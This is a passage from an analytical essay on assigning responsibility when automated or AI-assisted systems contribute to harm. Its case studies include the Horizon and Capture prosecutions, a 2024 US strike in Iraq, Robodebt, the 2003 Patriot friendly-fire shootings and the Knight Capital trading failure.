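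The presumption has so far remained in force despite the scandal. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on it, as Dillon reported in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, and in February 2026 a group of peers proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment, as published by UK Parliament, would bring back section 69 and require prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords on 11 February that dangerous practices with criminal evidence had already led to serious wrongful convictions and risked many more, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). On 10 March Lord Beamish, another supporter, complained to the House about "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", as Parallel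 Parliament records. He also wanted any change to court procedure to cover civil cases.

Section 69 might not be enough anyway. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* describes the case of Narinder Aujla, a subpostmaster in Dudley. About a year after he started using Capture, losses appeared that he couldn't explain. He covered the small ones with his own money. When they grew, the Post Office helpline advised him to roll them over to the following week, and each time he did, the total increased. A court convicted him of theft in March 1998, while section 69 was still in force. In 1997, solicitors for Patricia Owen, another subpostmaster convicted of theft, commissioned computing consultants to examine Capture, and the consultants identified several faults that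 users would not necessarily notice. So outsiders could find the faults at the time if they had an expert and access to the program. The Commission has sent both convictions to the Court of Appeal.

### The strike that nobody could classify

Missing records were the problem in the Iraqi case Hehir mentioned. The US government's statement about it originated in an investigation by Airwars and The Independent and concerned one strike.

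On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to narrow down targets for those strikes (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). She said that the algorithms only helped to find possible targets and did not verify them, and that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end".

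The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died when a strike hit a parked car a few meters from him. When Airwars asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting. The spokesperson then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85".

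To Airwars, the second answer appears to contradict the first. Both can be true, but then the first is nearly worthless. If nobody recorded which strikes relied on Maven, an investigator who opened the file would find no sign of AI whether or not an algorithm had picked out the car. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm. It says they are meant mainly to evaluate reports of such harm, and that none so far has examined the technology behind the choice of target.

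Later accounts have made the story sound more certain. Prospect says the Airwars investigation confirmed that the strike used AI targeting, but Airwars put a question mark in its headline and relied on an inference from Moore's interview. The evidence supports only the claim that the military publicly credited AI with helping to choose a night's targets and, two years later, could not say whether a particular death resulted from that use of AI. If a human did check each step, as Moore said, then someone approved this target, with or without an algorithm's help. An investigator would ask why an officer trusted the algorithm's detection if there was one, and why an officer made the identification if there was not.

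The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven, has since created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. A notice on an image would help in a case like al-Rawi's only if someone copied it into the strike file, which logging rules could require. The notice would not address bad information from other sources, such as the faulty intelligence that Hehir links to the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran.

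### Does ignorance remove the blame?

There is a simple argument that opacity leaves nobody to blame. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew, or could have known, what they were doing. A user of an opaque system can't know that a particular output is wrong, and the developer couldn't have foreseen the error. So neither of them deserves blame when the user acts on it.

Baum and colleagues make this argument with a hiring example. Herbert, a human resources manager, is filling an important post, and a program ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants. The ranking may depend on her race, or on a proxy for it such as her zip code or hobbies. If Herbert rejects April on the program's recommendation, he is responsible for rejecting her, but he may not be responsible for discriminating against her, since he did not know he was doing so. A person can be responsible for an act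 under one description but not under another, and an opaque program can hide the most important description from the person who acts on its recommendation.

One reply is that Herbert's company chose to use a program it did not understand. Wood and Rebera accept that using an opaque system can be negligent when the user can foresee dangers that its unpredictability could cause. The user needn't foresee the particular error. For example, a hospital manager who buys an untested diagnostic tool can foresee that it will probably fail some patients, even if she cannot predict which ones.

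Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations she thought possible, is one way to quantify this. Suppose the warehouse analyst believes that one in ten buildings with a score in the nineties is harmless, and that her nomination decides whether aircraft strike. For each nomination she makes on the score alone, her degree of blame for destroying a harmless building is 1/10, which is low and seems fair for a single case. But if she nominates 50 such buildings, she should expect to destroy about five harmless ones, and could hardly claim to be surprised by the result. Whoever told her to work this way could also have predicted it.

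Baum and colleagues doubt that this reply covers every case. Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the discrimination, so no earlier careless choice is to blame. And if the only person at fault works for the developer, the many companies that use the program have little reason to be careful as long as it stays on the market. The first point is weaker than it was in 2022, because any employer who buys a hiring program has had plenty of warning that such programs can be biased. An employer who didn't test for bias would have trouble calling it unforeseeable, though a new kind of error could still leave nobody at fault.

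Another reply from Wood and Rebera is that a later human step can catch an error that no one could have predicted. In their example, security services use an opaque program to flag threats, and it flags an unarmed man. The officer on duty looks at the video, sees that he is unarmed and does nothing further. She can catch the error without knowing why the program made it. If the same program were in an autonomous weapon that had flown out of radio range, nobody could stop it.

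The officer succeeds because she has evidence that doesn't come from the program. An analyst with only the number 94 has no video, and an officer with the video may still trust the flag too quickly. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that she can intervene. They propose training people in practical judgment, the ability of an experienced person of good character to see what a situation calls for without working through a rulebook. A targeting program might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss the reasons for not attacking him. They believe that people with such judgment and a minimum of knowledge about a system can use it responsibly even if they don't fully understand it.

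That may well be right about how to avoid bad decisions, but it is less help to an investigator. Wood and Rebera hold that this kind of judgment is hard to set out systematically, so an officer who exercised it well may be unable to show afterward that she did more than guess, and her approval can leave the same record as a careless one.

### Whether explanations repair the loss

Baum and colleagues prefer to give the person in the loop an explanation. They argue that Herbert can be fully responsible for his decision only if he has an explanation of the program's recommendation available, and that the most useful explanations give reasons, meaning considerations for or against hiring someone. A list of the weights that most influenced the recommendation would also be an explanation, but Herbert could not compare it with anything he knows.

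Reasons are most valuable when the person and the program disagree. If Herbert thinks April is the strongest candidate and the program ranks her last without giving reasons, he can't tell whether its ranking reflects something he missed or simply bias, so he has no good basis for overruling it or for giving in. If the program reports that she has a two-year gap in her employment, and he knows she spent those years running a family business, he can set the objection aside and say why. Baum and colleagues also consider a case in which the program's recommendation is the best one given its data, but the human knows a further fact that shows it to be terrible only when combined with that data. If the program doesn't reveal what it relied on, they think it would be wrong to hold the human responsible for the bad decision.

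All this depends on the stated reasons being the real ones. Baum and colleagues call it an open question how to make reason explanations fit systems that do not obviously work with reasons. Large language models have made the question more pressing because they will produce a plausible reason for almost anything on request. But that text is another output of an opaque network, and its fluency is no evidence that it describes what happened inside the network.

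Anyone with access to the program can do a basic check of a stated reason by changing one input and running it again. If Herbert changes only April's zip code and she rises from last place to third, but the program still reports that she lacks management experience, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Passing this test doesn't prove an explanation true, because another input that nobody thought to change may have mattered more.

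A false explanation can do more damage than none. If Herbert gets no explanation, he at least knows that he doesn't understand the recommendation. A plausible false one will probably make him think he does, and his file will contain a sensible reason for rejecting April that had nothing to do with her ranking. A tribunal that later reads the file will see a manager who knew what he was doing, and may hold him responsible for a judgment he never really had the chance to make.

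Even a true explanation helps only the people who receive it. If the company shows Herbert the program's reasons but keeps no copy, April's lawyer is no better off than the investigators in Iraq. Seema Misra needed the Post Office to disclose what it knew about Horizon's bugs, not an account of how the software added up her takings.

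## Distribution: when many people each contribute a part

Even when the software is simple and the records are good, an investigator may be unable to say who made a decision. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on the basis of easily checked arithmetic, and officials left thousands of documents. It still took until 2026 for an official body to find that two named people had acted corruptly, partly because so many offices had handled the scheme.

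The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He thought the usual solutions distorted the idea of responsibility. Hierarchical responsibility blames whoever is at the top, even if that person knew nothing. Collective responsibility blames the whole organization, so a clerk who objected shares the blame with the manager who overruled her. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by what their acts caused and whether they acted willingly.

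Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of accepting bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and ownership without liability, which lets a company profit from software without answering for the harm it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, argues that all four barriers create new difficulties with machine learning. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which develops the same analysis, explains that many hands obscure who caused an error, while talk of "bugs" obscures the fact that anyone acted wrongly. The barriers can reinforce each other, since everyone who worked on a faulty program has an interest in calling the fault a bug.

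### Divided knowledge and skipped checks

At least three things can go wrong when people share a decision. Each person may know too little to notice a mistake. Each may skip a check because they expect somebody else to do it. Or the group may combine its members' honest answers into a decision that most of them think is wrong.

Suppose the engineers who trained the program in the warehouse example know that it has seen very few photographs of grain stores, and a liaison officer knows that grain merchants rent most of the large buildings in the district. Anyone who knew both facts would expect the program to mistake grain stores for ammunition depots, but the engineers and the officer never speak to each other. An investigator should ask whose job it was to bring the facts together, because she will find nothing to criticize in what each of them knew. If a manager had that job and neglected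 it, his neglect is a human cause of the mistake. If nobody had it, she needs to find out who organized the work that way.

Skipped checks are a different problem, because the knowledge may be easily available to anyone who looks. Some reliance on other people is unavoidable. A military lawyer who re-identified every building from the original images would have no time left for the legal review. But people may check less carefully when they know that someone else will check too. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors. Two such reviewers working independently would catch 96%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only half, together they catch 75%, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone, even though the file looks safer with two signatures.

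### When a group decides what most of its members reject

Three officials must judge whether a strike is lawful. In this simplified case it is lawful only if the site is in military use and the expected civilian harm is proportionate to the military advantage. Official C doubts that the site is in military use, but assumes it is when judging whether the harm would be proportionate.

| Official | Is the site in military use? | Is the expected harm proportionate? | Is the strike lawful? |
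|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If headquarters counts the votes on each of the first two questions, both pass by two to one and the strike goes ahead. If it asks the officials directly whether the strike is lawful, they vote no by two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed much of the theory, proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers to linked questions like these, whatever the members think.

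The pattern arises only when the officials disagree in a particular way. If each official were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of answers to the first two questions, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. Officials who read the same file will usually agree more than this assumption implies, so the true figure is probably lower.

Under the but-for test, A, B and C each caused the strike. It would not have happened if B had denied that the site was in military use, if C had called the harm excessive, or if A had said no to either question. Yet only A believed the strike was lawful. B could have stopped it by lying about military use or by objecting to the procedure, but she may not have known that she needed to do either. In a large headquarters, intelligence officers and lawyers may answer on separate forms, with software combining the results, so nobody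 sees that their answers together produce a decision most of them would reject.

Braham and van Hees (2009) write in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that Pettit claims to have found a "problem of no hands", in which a group is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members are. They think such conclusions are too hasty. The example partly supports them, because somebody chose to count the votes question by question, and that choice settled the outcome. But whoever made the choice may have done so years earlier, with no idea that it would matter.

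### An experiment on shared decisions

Sharing a decision may also change what people choose. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, with 252 participants in Bonn, most of them undergraduates. In one condition, 124 people decided alone. Each could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and save it. The other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. The payments to each person were the same, but all eight mice died if even one member chose to kill. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the study, which participants learned only afterward.

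Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The difference is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Every mouse in every group died, so the effect on the mice was far larger than the effect on people's choices.

Most of that effect came from the rule that all eight people had to refuse for the mice to live. If people in groups had chosen exactly as people did alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54 to the eighth power, or about 0.7%, so nearly all the mice would still have died.

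Falk and colleagues explain the change in behavior with a simple model. Refusing the €10 payment saves the eight mice only if the other seven people also refuse, so the expected benefit of refusing is the value a person puts on the mice's lives multiplied by the probability, in that person's opinion, that the others will all refuse. Someone who cares only about consequences will take the money if this benefit is €10 or less. Such a person who thinks the probability is 1 in 10 will therefore refuse only if they value the mice's lives at more than €100. People who think killing is wrong whatever the others do will always refuse, and the researchers use the model to estimate that they make up 13.6% of the participants.

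The participants' beliefs fit this account. Those who thought they were less likely to be decisive chose to kill more often, with a rank correlation of −0.54. The researchers asked about beliefs right after the choice, so some people may have told themselves that the mice were doomed to justify taking the money. Falk and colleagues partly answer this concern with a second experiment, in which participants chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. They asked uninvolved observers to predict the results, and the observers' beliefs were very similar to the participants'. People in groups were again more selfish, and when they chose one after another, almost nobody refused the money once an earlier member had taken it.

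The participants were students making a single artificial choice, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a ministry or an army. The reasoning behind the effect could apply wherever any one of several people can bring about the outcome, which is the arrangement that lowers each approver's degree of responsibility. If every official has a working veto, a refusal always prevents the outcome, so no one can excuse an approval by saying that refusing would have changed nothing. An official who expects her superiors to override her veto may still reason this way.

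### Developers, integrators and users

AI systems add people to the decision chain, many of them outside the organization that makes the decision. Some companies collect and label data, and others train models on it. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) draws attention to integrators, the project managers, engineers, lawyers and interface specialists who fit an AI system into an organization's existing work. The paper is about decisions to go to war, not the choice of targets, but a targeting program like the one in the warehouse example involves much the same division of labor.

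| Group | Part in the warehouse strike | What its members may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data providers | Label photographs as depots or other buildings | What anyone will use the labels for |
| Developers | Train the model and measure its errors | The district, and the law on targeting |
| Integrators | Connect the model to the headquarters' systems, set the score at which a building appears on screen, and train the analysts | How the labelers treated doubtful photographs |
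| Users | Nominate, review and approve the target | How the model works and when it fails |

Developers often know little about military affairs or politics, and the people who use their systems often have little technical training. Integrators need both kinds of knowledge, and they may be the only people who understand both what the model can do and how officers will use it. Yet Müller and colleagues observe that nobody notices integrators as long as they do their job well.

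Integrators are also often junior to the users. Müller and colleagues warn that this can make integrators keep their worries to themselves, and that politicians or senior officers can overrule them or dismiss those who are outside consultants. An integrator may therefore understand a system's faults better than anyone but have no real opportunity to act on them, while the commander who has the authority to act does not understand them. Müller and colleagues note that integrators have some bargaining power, because nobody can install the system properly without them, but leave open whether integrators could or should use it to change decisions about war.

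An integrator who speaks up may have trouble proving the point. Müller and colleagues compare AI advice on going to war with cryptography, where a failure can become apparent because the enemy reads the messages and acts on them. If a government attacks first because a program classified troop movements as preparations for an invasion, nobody can find out whether the invasion would have come. Their example of what happens without integrators is the 2025 leak of American plans for an operation in Yemen. An official's phone had saved a journalist's number under the wrong name after an automatic contact suggestion, and the journalist ended up in a group chat about the operation. Müller and colleagues are certain that well-trained integrators would have caught the problem, which seems optimistic, since senior officials can easily ignore integrators' advice.

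### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The system was meant to find welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported, and it involved no machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it took a person's employment income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for money.

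Suppose a cook earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore treats her as having concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. She will receive a demand unless she can produce evidence to the contrary, possibly from years ago, since the scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11.

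Officials told the anti-corruption commission that compliance officers had previously used averages only as a last resort, after trying to get better information from the recipient and third parties such as employers. Under Robodebt, the department stopped seeking that information, which saved a lot of work by removing the one person who would have looked closely at the cook's case.

The Department of Human Services developed the scheme in consultation with the Department of Social Services, which had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, authorized further work on the proposal in February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, later found that the paper given to the committee disclosed neither the averaging nor the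 legal problem.

At almost every stage, people relied on somebody else. Members of the committee worked from summaries by the finance department and paid little attention to the full proposals. The social services portfolio alone had submitted 51. Ministers trusted the signatures of department heads. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had assurances from Human Services that it would not use averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the branch of Human Services that developed the scheme was profoundly ignorant of social security law and failed to involve the department's lawyers properly. Lawyers Weekly reported that lawyers in the two departments also failed to share their advice with each other.

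A question from the minister might have made no difference. The anti-corruption commission considered what would have happened if Morrison had asked why Social Services no longer thought the law had to change. The head of the department would presumably have asked Wilson, who would have asked one of her officials, and he had by then changed his mind. The minister would probably have been told that the department now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. Several senior people would have backed this reassuring answer, but none of them had independent legal advice that it was true.

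The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in The New Daily, 2023). According to The Daily Aus's *‘Crude and cruel’*, she criticized Morrison for taking the proposal to Cabinet without the necessary information and accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality. In a sealed chapter, she referred Morrison and five senior public servants to the anti-corruption commission.

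Australia's Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the Robodebt referrals because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. An independent inspector then found that its commissioner had committed "officer misconduct" by not fully removing himself from that decision, The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell at the first hurdle* reports. The commission reconsidered and began an investigation in April 2025.

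The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet paper was being prepared, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The commission concluded that she left the 2014 legal advice out of one reply, and in another made a claim she knew was misleading, that the departments had adjusted the use of averaging in response to earlier concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with the law, and it continued for more than two years.

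The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It held that a minister is ultimately responsible for a misleading Cabinet paper, but not necessarily because of any personal failing, and that Morrison was entitled to rely on his department. The finding does not fully answer Holmes's criticism, because a minister can fail in his duties to Cabinet without being dishonest or corrupt.

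The government canceled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected. Individuals have faced more limited consequences. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. The commission cannot impose penalties, and both had retired from the public service. IDM noted that five of the six people were also referred to the Australian Public Service Commission, which can impose sanctions.

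In a 2021 judgment in the recipients' class action, Justice Murphy called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He recalled the saying that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. The later investigation, which heard from more than 40 witnesses, found both blunders and at least two deliberate deceptions. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because an official who receives a deliberately false assurance from another department will have much the same file as one who receives an honest but mistaken one.

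### Does sharing responsibility dilute it?

One objection is that a decision to which many people contribute has many people to blame, because sharing responsibility does not reduce it. If two people steal a piano together, each is fully guilty of the theft. The law sometimes treats damages the same way. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of the people who wrongfully caused it.

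The objection is right about people who understood what they were contributing to. In the Bonn experiment, every group member who chose to kill knew that this choice alone was enough to kill all eight of the group's mice. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former Enron finance chief who went to prison after helping to conceal the company's losses. He said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this did not excuse him. Similarly, other officials' failure to get legal advice does not make Withnell's deception less serious.

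The claim that everyone in a decision chain is fully responsible is less convincing for people whose own part was innocent. The worker who labeled photographs of grain stores did not know about the strike, and official B honestly answered the question headquarters asked her. Neither was fully to blame in the first place, because the division of work kept them from knowing enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long-running dispute about how to hold a group responsible without being unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. Calling everyone fully responsible would be unfair to the labeler and would not help an investigator find the manager who should have known better.

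Even when sharing a decision does not reduce anyone's responsibility, each person's responsibility has to be proved separately. In the Robodebt case, this took eleven years from when the Cabinet committee approved the proposal. The anti-corruption commission thought the most effective safeguard would have been to attach an independent lawyer's written opinion to the proposal before ministers saw it. One identifiable person would then have had to say whether the scheme was legal, a question that ministers in 2015 thought their departments had settled.

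## Speed: when there is no time to decide

The officials behind Robodebt had months to ask whether the scheme was legal. In other cases, the person who must decide has the knowledge, the case file and the authority to do so, but not enough time.

Sometimes a single event leaves only seconds to decide, as when a missile seems to be flying toward the crew that must choose whether to shoot it down. In other cases the problem is volume. A benefits claim does not need an answer within seconds, but if enough claims arrive, the staff will have only seconds for each. Hiring more reviewers would help the benefits office but would not give the crew more time.

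### The time budget

Anyone who knows the staffing and the caseload can work out the most time that reviewers could spend on each case:

Seconds per case = (reviewers × working seconds per reviewer) / cases

Four reviewers who each work eight hours a day have 192 seconds per case if 600 cases arrive that day, and 19.2 seconds if 6,000 arrive.

These figures are upper bounds, because reviewers also eat, open files, write down their reasons and ask each other questions. If that takes two hours of each person's day, the 192 seconds fall to 144. Cases also tend to arrive in bunches. If half of the 600 come in during the last two hours and must be answered that day, the reviewers have at most 96 seconds for each. Difficult cases leave less time for the rest. With 600 cases, the reviewers could spend 15 minutes on one case in ten and still have 113 seconds for each of the others. With 6,000, they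 could spend 15 minutes on each of 128 cases but would have no time for the other 5,872.

An investigator can use the time budget without knowing what the reviewers were thinking. If reading a file takes ten minutes and the budget allows 19 seconds, the reviewers can't have read the files for most of the cases they approved. The budget can't prove that any particular approval was careless, because it doesn't show which cases got proper attention. It is also easy to misuse when the number of reviewers is unknown. War on the Rocks divides a day by the thousand strikes widely reported for the recent war with Iran and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is correct only if the military made its decisions one at a time.

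### Scarcity that organizations create

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes time pressure inherent in a situation from time pressure induced by an organization. Its example of inherent pressure is nuclear early warning, since a missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch. Pressure is induced when superiors push their staff to keep up with the software, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, where some target reviews are said to have taken about 20 seconds.

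An investigator can use this distinction to decide where to look. Nobody in the missile crew's organization chose the speed of the missile. But if four reviewers face 6,000 claims, a manager helped cause their haste by deciding how many people to hire and how soon each claim needed an answer, and probably had weeks to think about it.

The line between the two kinds of scarcity is not always clear. Physics sets a missile's flight time, but leaders have to decide within it only if their policy is to retaliate before the warheads land. Commanders can also say that a faster enemy forces them to hurry, but accepting that argument would make almost any deadline in war inherent. One way to test such a claim is to ask whether waiting an hour would have changed the outcome. The warehouse that the program scored 94 would still have been there after an hour, but a truck might have left.

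Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI can give leaders more time to think by detecting a nuclear launch sooner, as some people hope. Because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, someone has to check the system's output, and the checking may use up all the time saved. They point out that high average accuracy is weak evidence that a particular alarm is real, that these systems can make mistakes no person would make, and that their opacity slows down the checking.

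But officials have to check alarms from existing sensors too, so only the extra checking time counts against AI. If software detects a launch three minutes sooner than a radar operator, leaders gain time as long as its alarms take less than three extra minutes to check. Amoroso and colleagues don't measure how much sooner AI would detect a launch or how much longer its alarms would take to check, so their argument gives reason to doubt that AI would help but doesn't prove that it wouldn't.

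### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defense missiles shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait on the night of 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq on 2 April, killing the pilot.

Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes the history of these modes in *Patriot Wars*. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Hawley's early studies suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army's guidance in 1984 was not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi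 ballistic missiles came too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was pleased with the results and afterward cut the training and experience of its crews. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but nobody acted on it.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). A symbol on their radar screen indicated that a missile designed to home in on radar signals was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, so they fired, as their self-defense rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

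So the crew's decision passes the but-for test, but the crew had little reason to wait. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The British board of inquiry traced much of the accident to choices that other people had made with far more than a minute to think:

- Patriot's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
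- Training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms.
- The battery went into action while its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them.
- The battery had not loaded one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft.

The Tornado's identification system also had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The board lists "autonomous" operation among the factors, by which it means that the battery had poor links to its headquarters, not that the missile fired itself. The Ministry of Defence says the battery's crew launched the missile, although Hawley blames both shootings partly on the Army's reliance on automatic operation.

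After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker then looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked onto the F/A-18.

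The director either did not know or did not remember that his order to get ready would act as an order to fire. This was a result of the same safeguard that gave him a chance to look again. An outsider can identify him and show that his order made the difference, but he did not understand what he was choosing.

In US Central Command's account, as summarized in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for a missile, each one's report made the others more confident, and the command center ordered two launches. The director fired intentionally in this account, contrary to Hawley's. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, which Hawley considered hindsight. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.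 It had also found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It judged the missile defense a substantial success, but thought the largely automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at, friendly aircraft were the targets in two of its 11 engagements. A crew that knew this might have hesitated, but its training made that less likely. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot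 missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that their skill at tracking other aircraft had atrophied.

More time would not have solved everything. The major general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds. After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense. This restored a slower human decision, but Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

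### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

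The faulty program split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent these to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was used to stop Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg, which reused the flag, or setting, that had switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. When orders carrying the flag reached that server on 1 August, they activated Power Peg, and the counter no longer stopped it.

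| When | What people at Knight did | What could have prevented or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left it on the servers | Deleting it |
| 2005 | Moved the counter without retesting Power Peg | A test |
| From 27 July 2012 | Missed one of eight servers | A check by a second technician |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Did not act on 97 automatic e-mails that read "Power Peg disabled" | Treating the e-mails as alerts |
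| 1 August, after 9:30 a.m. | Kept the system connected while looking for the fault | Clear guidance on when to disconnect |

The system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Staff could not have reviewed each trade, but they could have disconnected the system. Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up on a monitoring screen, which did not show the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

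If Knight had deleted Power Peg, tested it after moving the counter, or updated all eight servers, the runaway orders would probably have stopped when they should have. Each omission therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale. Their degrees of blame differ. A programmer in 2005 could hardly have foreseen that a colleague would reuse an old flag seven years later. The managers who did not require a second check in 2012 had more warning, because in October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

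### Does speed remove the human cause?

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, write that as AI systems become more autonomous, human authority shifts to the earlier stages of design and authorization and spreads among designers, commanders and operators, making it less clear who caused an outcome. The Knight case supports only part of this. No person chose any of the 4 million trades, but the SEC could date human choices going back nine years and explain how each contributed to the outcome. Those choices were made slowly, and records of some of them survived.

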